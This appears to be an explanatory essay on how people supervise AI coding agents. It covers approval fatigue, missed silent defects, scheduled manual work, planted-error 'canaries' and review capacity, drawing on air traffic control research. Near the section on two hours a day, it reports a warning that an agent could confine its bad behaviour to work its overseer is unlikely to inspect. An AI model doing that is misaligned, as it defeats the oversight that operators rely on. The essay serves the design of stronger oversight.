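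Experience seems to change how people supervise. The blog post *The Data Is In, and It's Weird* (2026) relays Anthropic's usage data, in which new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9 percent of the time compared with 5 percent for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* links these interruptions to complex tasks and to moments when something looks unusual. Supervisors may use their attention better by skipping routine approvals and watching for signs of trouble. However, experienced users may differ from new ones in other ways, because people who had bad results early on may have stopped using the tool.

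In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 31.8 percent of survey respondents said they paid less attention after an agent had worked reliably several times. One interviewee, rushing to finish, often approved requests without much thought. Another felt that following an agent too closely defeated the purpose of having one.

Earlier military research found a similar effect. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment in which a decision aid recommended which enemy unit to engage. People made much less accurate decisions when the aid's advice was wrong, especially when the aid was right 80 percent of the time rather than 60 percent. As agents improve, their remaining mistakes may become harder for people to catch.

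How visible a mistake is also affects whether people catch it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that the checks did not reveal. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when they were highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect, while others saw evidence of it and misread it. Thackray and Touchstone found the same contrast between obvious and hidden faults on a radar screen.

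The evidence on lost skill is weaker. One of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before the experiment felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now generated everything. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review research that links long use of automation and AI to loss of skill and weaker critical thinking. They argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities it requires. Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation, from chatbots or from people's own accounts.

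None of these studies tested whether doing some of the work by hand helps people catch an agent's mistakes. Anthropic's method could be adapted to test this. Midway through a long session, some testers would do a coding task unaided, others would take a break, and the rest would keep approving requests. The dangerous command would come later, when only about 5 percent of people normally refuse it. Researchers would need roughly 430 testers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 10 percent. The total, about 1,300, is not much more than the number of testers Anthropic has already paid for.

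### What carries over from the control room

The simplest idea to borrow is a scheduled period of manual work. Someone who oversees coding agents might fix one bug unaided each day. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, so half an hour of unaided work each weekday would take about an eighth of that time. Participants in the 1996 experiment spent a similar share of their time working manually, and ten minutes of it roughly doubled their detection of failures for a while.

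Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose regular practice without AI and rotation between assisted and unassisted versions of a task. They mainly want to preserve skill over months, whereas the 1996 researchers measured detection over the next 40 minutes. The daily exercise is easier to defend as skill practice than as a way to improve detection, since a later experiment did not reproduce the gain in detection.

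The choice of which task to return to the person also matters with AI agents. For a coding agent, the nearest equivalent to issuing clearances is planning. The person would decide which parts of the program to change and how to test them, and the agent would write the code and run the tests. People did best with a similar division of work in Kaber and Endsley's laboratory task.

An easier version is for supervisors to write down their own answer before they see the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues call this a pre-commitment mechanism and expect it to stop people from simply adopting the agent's view. It returns some of the thinking to supervisors without delaying the agent, which can work on its own answer in the meantime.

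Double thresholds would be useful if the trigger were the number of finished tasks waiting for review. The system might offer manual work when three or fewer are waiting and stop offering it once ten are waiting. But a programmer may need 15 minutes to understand a problem, so the system should normally let a person finish a task they have started, even if the queue grows.

In auto mode, Claude Code already goes back to asking the user for approval if the reviewing program blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. This happens when the agent runs into difficulties, regardless of how busy the user is. A user who has been doing something else for an hour may suddenly have to judge a series of commands that the program found risky. They would need a short account of what the agent was trying to do, much as a controller needs a briefing before taking over a sector.

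The case for proposing to return a task and waiting for an answer is at least as strong for AI agents as for air traffic control. If the supervisor doesn't reply, the agent can keep the task, or leave it unfinished if that is safe, whereas an aircraft can't wait in the same way.

### Where the comparison breaks down

No simple count measures how much work agents create for a supervisor. The number of agents is an even poorer guide to workload than the number of aircraft, because ten agents may be correcting spelling in documents while an eleventh changes how a company takes payments. The length of the review queue doesn't show how much thought the waiting work needs.

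People who supervise AI agents may also have no natural equivalent of light traffic, because they can start another agent whenever they have a spare moment, while a controller cannot add aircraft. OpenAI reports that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. Their managers might therefore have to set aside time for manual work.

Unlike controllers, many people who supervise agents don't watch them work. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked. Returning after half an hour to judge finished work is a different task from monitoring a screen throughout. If manual work helped in the 1996 study mainly by renewing the habit of looking at the dials, it might do little for someone reviewing a change to 40 files.

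Agent tasks can be hard to split or resume. A controller who accepts an aircraft can see its position, altitude and route, but a person who takes over a coding agent's task halfway through has to work out what the agent has changed, what it was about to do and why. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents produce plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than people can review them. It would usually be easier to give people whole tasks from the beginning, as the Delft researchers did with flights.

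The person may also be slower or less able than the agent. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a demonstration in which nine agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap on an AI safety research problem, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. The comparison was unequal because the agents had more than 800 hours of combined working time. But a manager who returned such a task to a person might wait a week for a worse result. A supervisor who never had the skill would also have to learn it, which takes much longer than a daily exercise.

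Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict which work its overseer is unlikely to inspect could confine its bad behaviour to that work. This is a reason to choose tasks for return or inspection at random, even though people find a predictable schedule easier to follow.

### What two hours a day would buy

If a person supervises agents that complete 200 tasks a day and takes back 2 percent of them, the person does four tasks a day. At 30 minutes each, these take two hours, and the other 196 give the person no practice. Each kind of task comes back about once every five working days if there are 20 equally common kinds, and about once every 50 if there are 200.

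The person could instead spend the two hours reviewing finished work. Suppose two of the 200 tasks contain a serious mistake, a review takes five minutes, and the person picks tasks at random.

| Use of the two hours | Tasks covered | Chance of covering at least one of the two faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Doing returned tasks by hand | 4 | 4% |
| Reviewing the agents' finished work | 24 | 23% |

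Manual work is therefore a poor way to find mistakes directly, so it is worthwhile for safety only if it makes the person better at reviewing. A supervisor with four hours a day could review 48 tasks, or do four by hand and review 24. The second plan catches as many mistakes only if the manual work doubles the share that the person notices. Detection roughly doubled in 1996, when the gain was at its largest. This calculation leaves out any long-term benefit to the person's skill, which may be the better reason to spend time on manual work.

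This is much harder with many agents. If a company runs 30,000 agents at once and each needs one minute of human attention an hour, it would need 500 people doing nothing else. Returning 2 percent of the agents' current tasks, at half an hour each, would add 300 hours of work. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. With so many agents, other software would have to do most of the checking. Returning some tasks to a small group of specialists could still help them stay able to investigate what that software flags.

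### Returned tasks and planted errors

A planted error is a known mistake that someone inserts into an agent's work to see whether the supervisor catches it. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries. They suggest that a supervisor who misses one could be given a break, a different task or more training.

Doing a returned task gives supervisors practice in the work itself, but it does not show how well they review an agent's work. Planting errors in the agent's work tests that skill while the agent keeps doing the job, and it may keep supervisors alert by giving them more errors to find. However, it does little to preserve the skill of writing a program or solving a research problem. A supervisor who only checks for planted errors could become good at spotting familiar faults and still be unable to take over from the agent.

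Planted errors are easier to use safely with agents than on a live radar screen. A software reviewer can examine a copy of the work, and the dangerous command that Anthropic's testers saw could never run. Planted errors would also take less time. Four of them at five minutes each would take 20 minutes, compared with two hours for the four returned tasks.

Planting errors has drawbacks. Someone has to make sure that none of them reach the finished product, and reviewers may learn to recognise the planted errors and overlook real ones. Mitchell and colleagues also note that measuring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results in performance evaluations.

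A company could combine the two by returning a similar task to anyone who misses a planted error. A miss may come from overload, so the company should return the task only when the review queue is short.

### How well tested each recommendation is

In the table, "tested with agents" means researchers have measured the point with people using AI agents. "Inferred" means the support comes from experiments with other kinds of automation. "Untested" means the idea is plausible, but no study described here has tried it as a remedy.

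| Recommendation | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do not rely on step-by-step approval to stop dangerous commands | Tested with agents | Anthropic's testers caught 13.6 percent, though the company has an interest in the result |
| Make failures visible wherever possible | Tested with agents | Dissanayake and colleagues found that people noticed visible failures much more readily than silent ones |
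| Schedule short spells of unaided work | Inferred | Laboratory participants caught more failures afterwards, but a later experiment found no significant gain |
| Return the planning and let the agent carry it out | Inferred | People did well with this division in a simple laboratory task |
| Use two thresholds and a minimum time for each return | Inferred | They prevent rapid switching, but nobody knows the right values for agent work |
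| Offer the task, and leave it with the agent if there is no reply | Inferred | People keep better track of who is doing a task when they make the switch themselves |
| Write down an answer before seeing the agent's | Untested | Mitchell and colleagues propose it to reduce reliance on the agent's view |
| Plant errors to keep reviewers alert | Untested | Anthropic used a planted command to measure attention, not to improve it |
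| Return a task after a missed planted error | Untested | A miss may also mean that the reviewer is overloaded |
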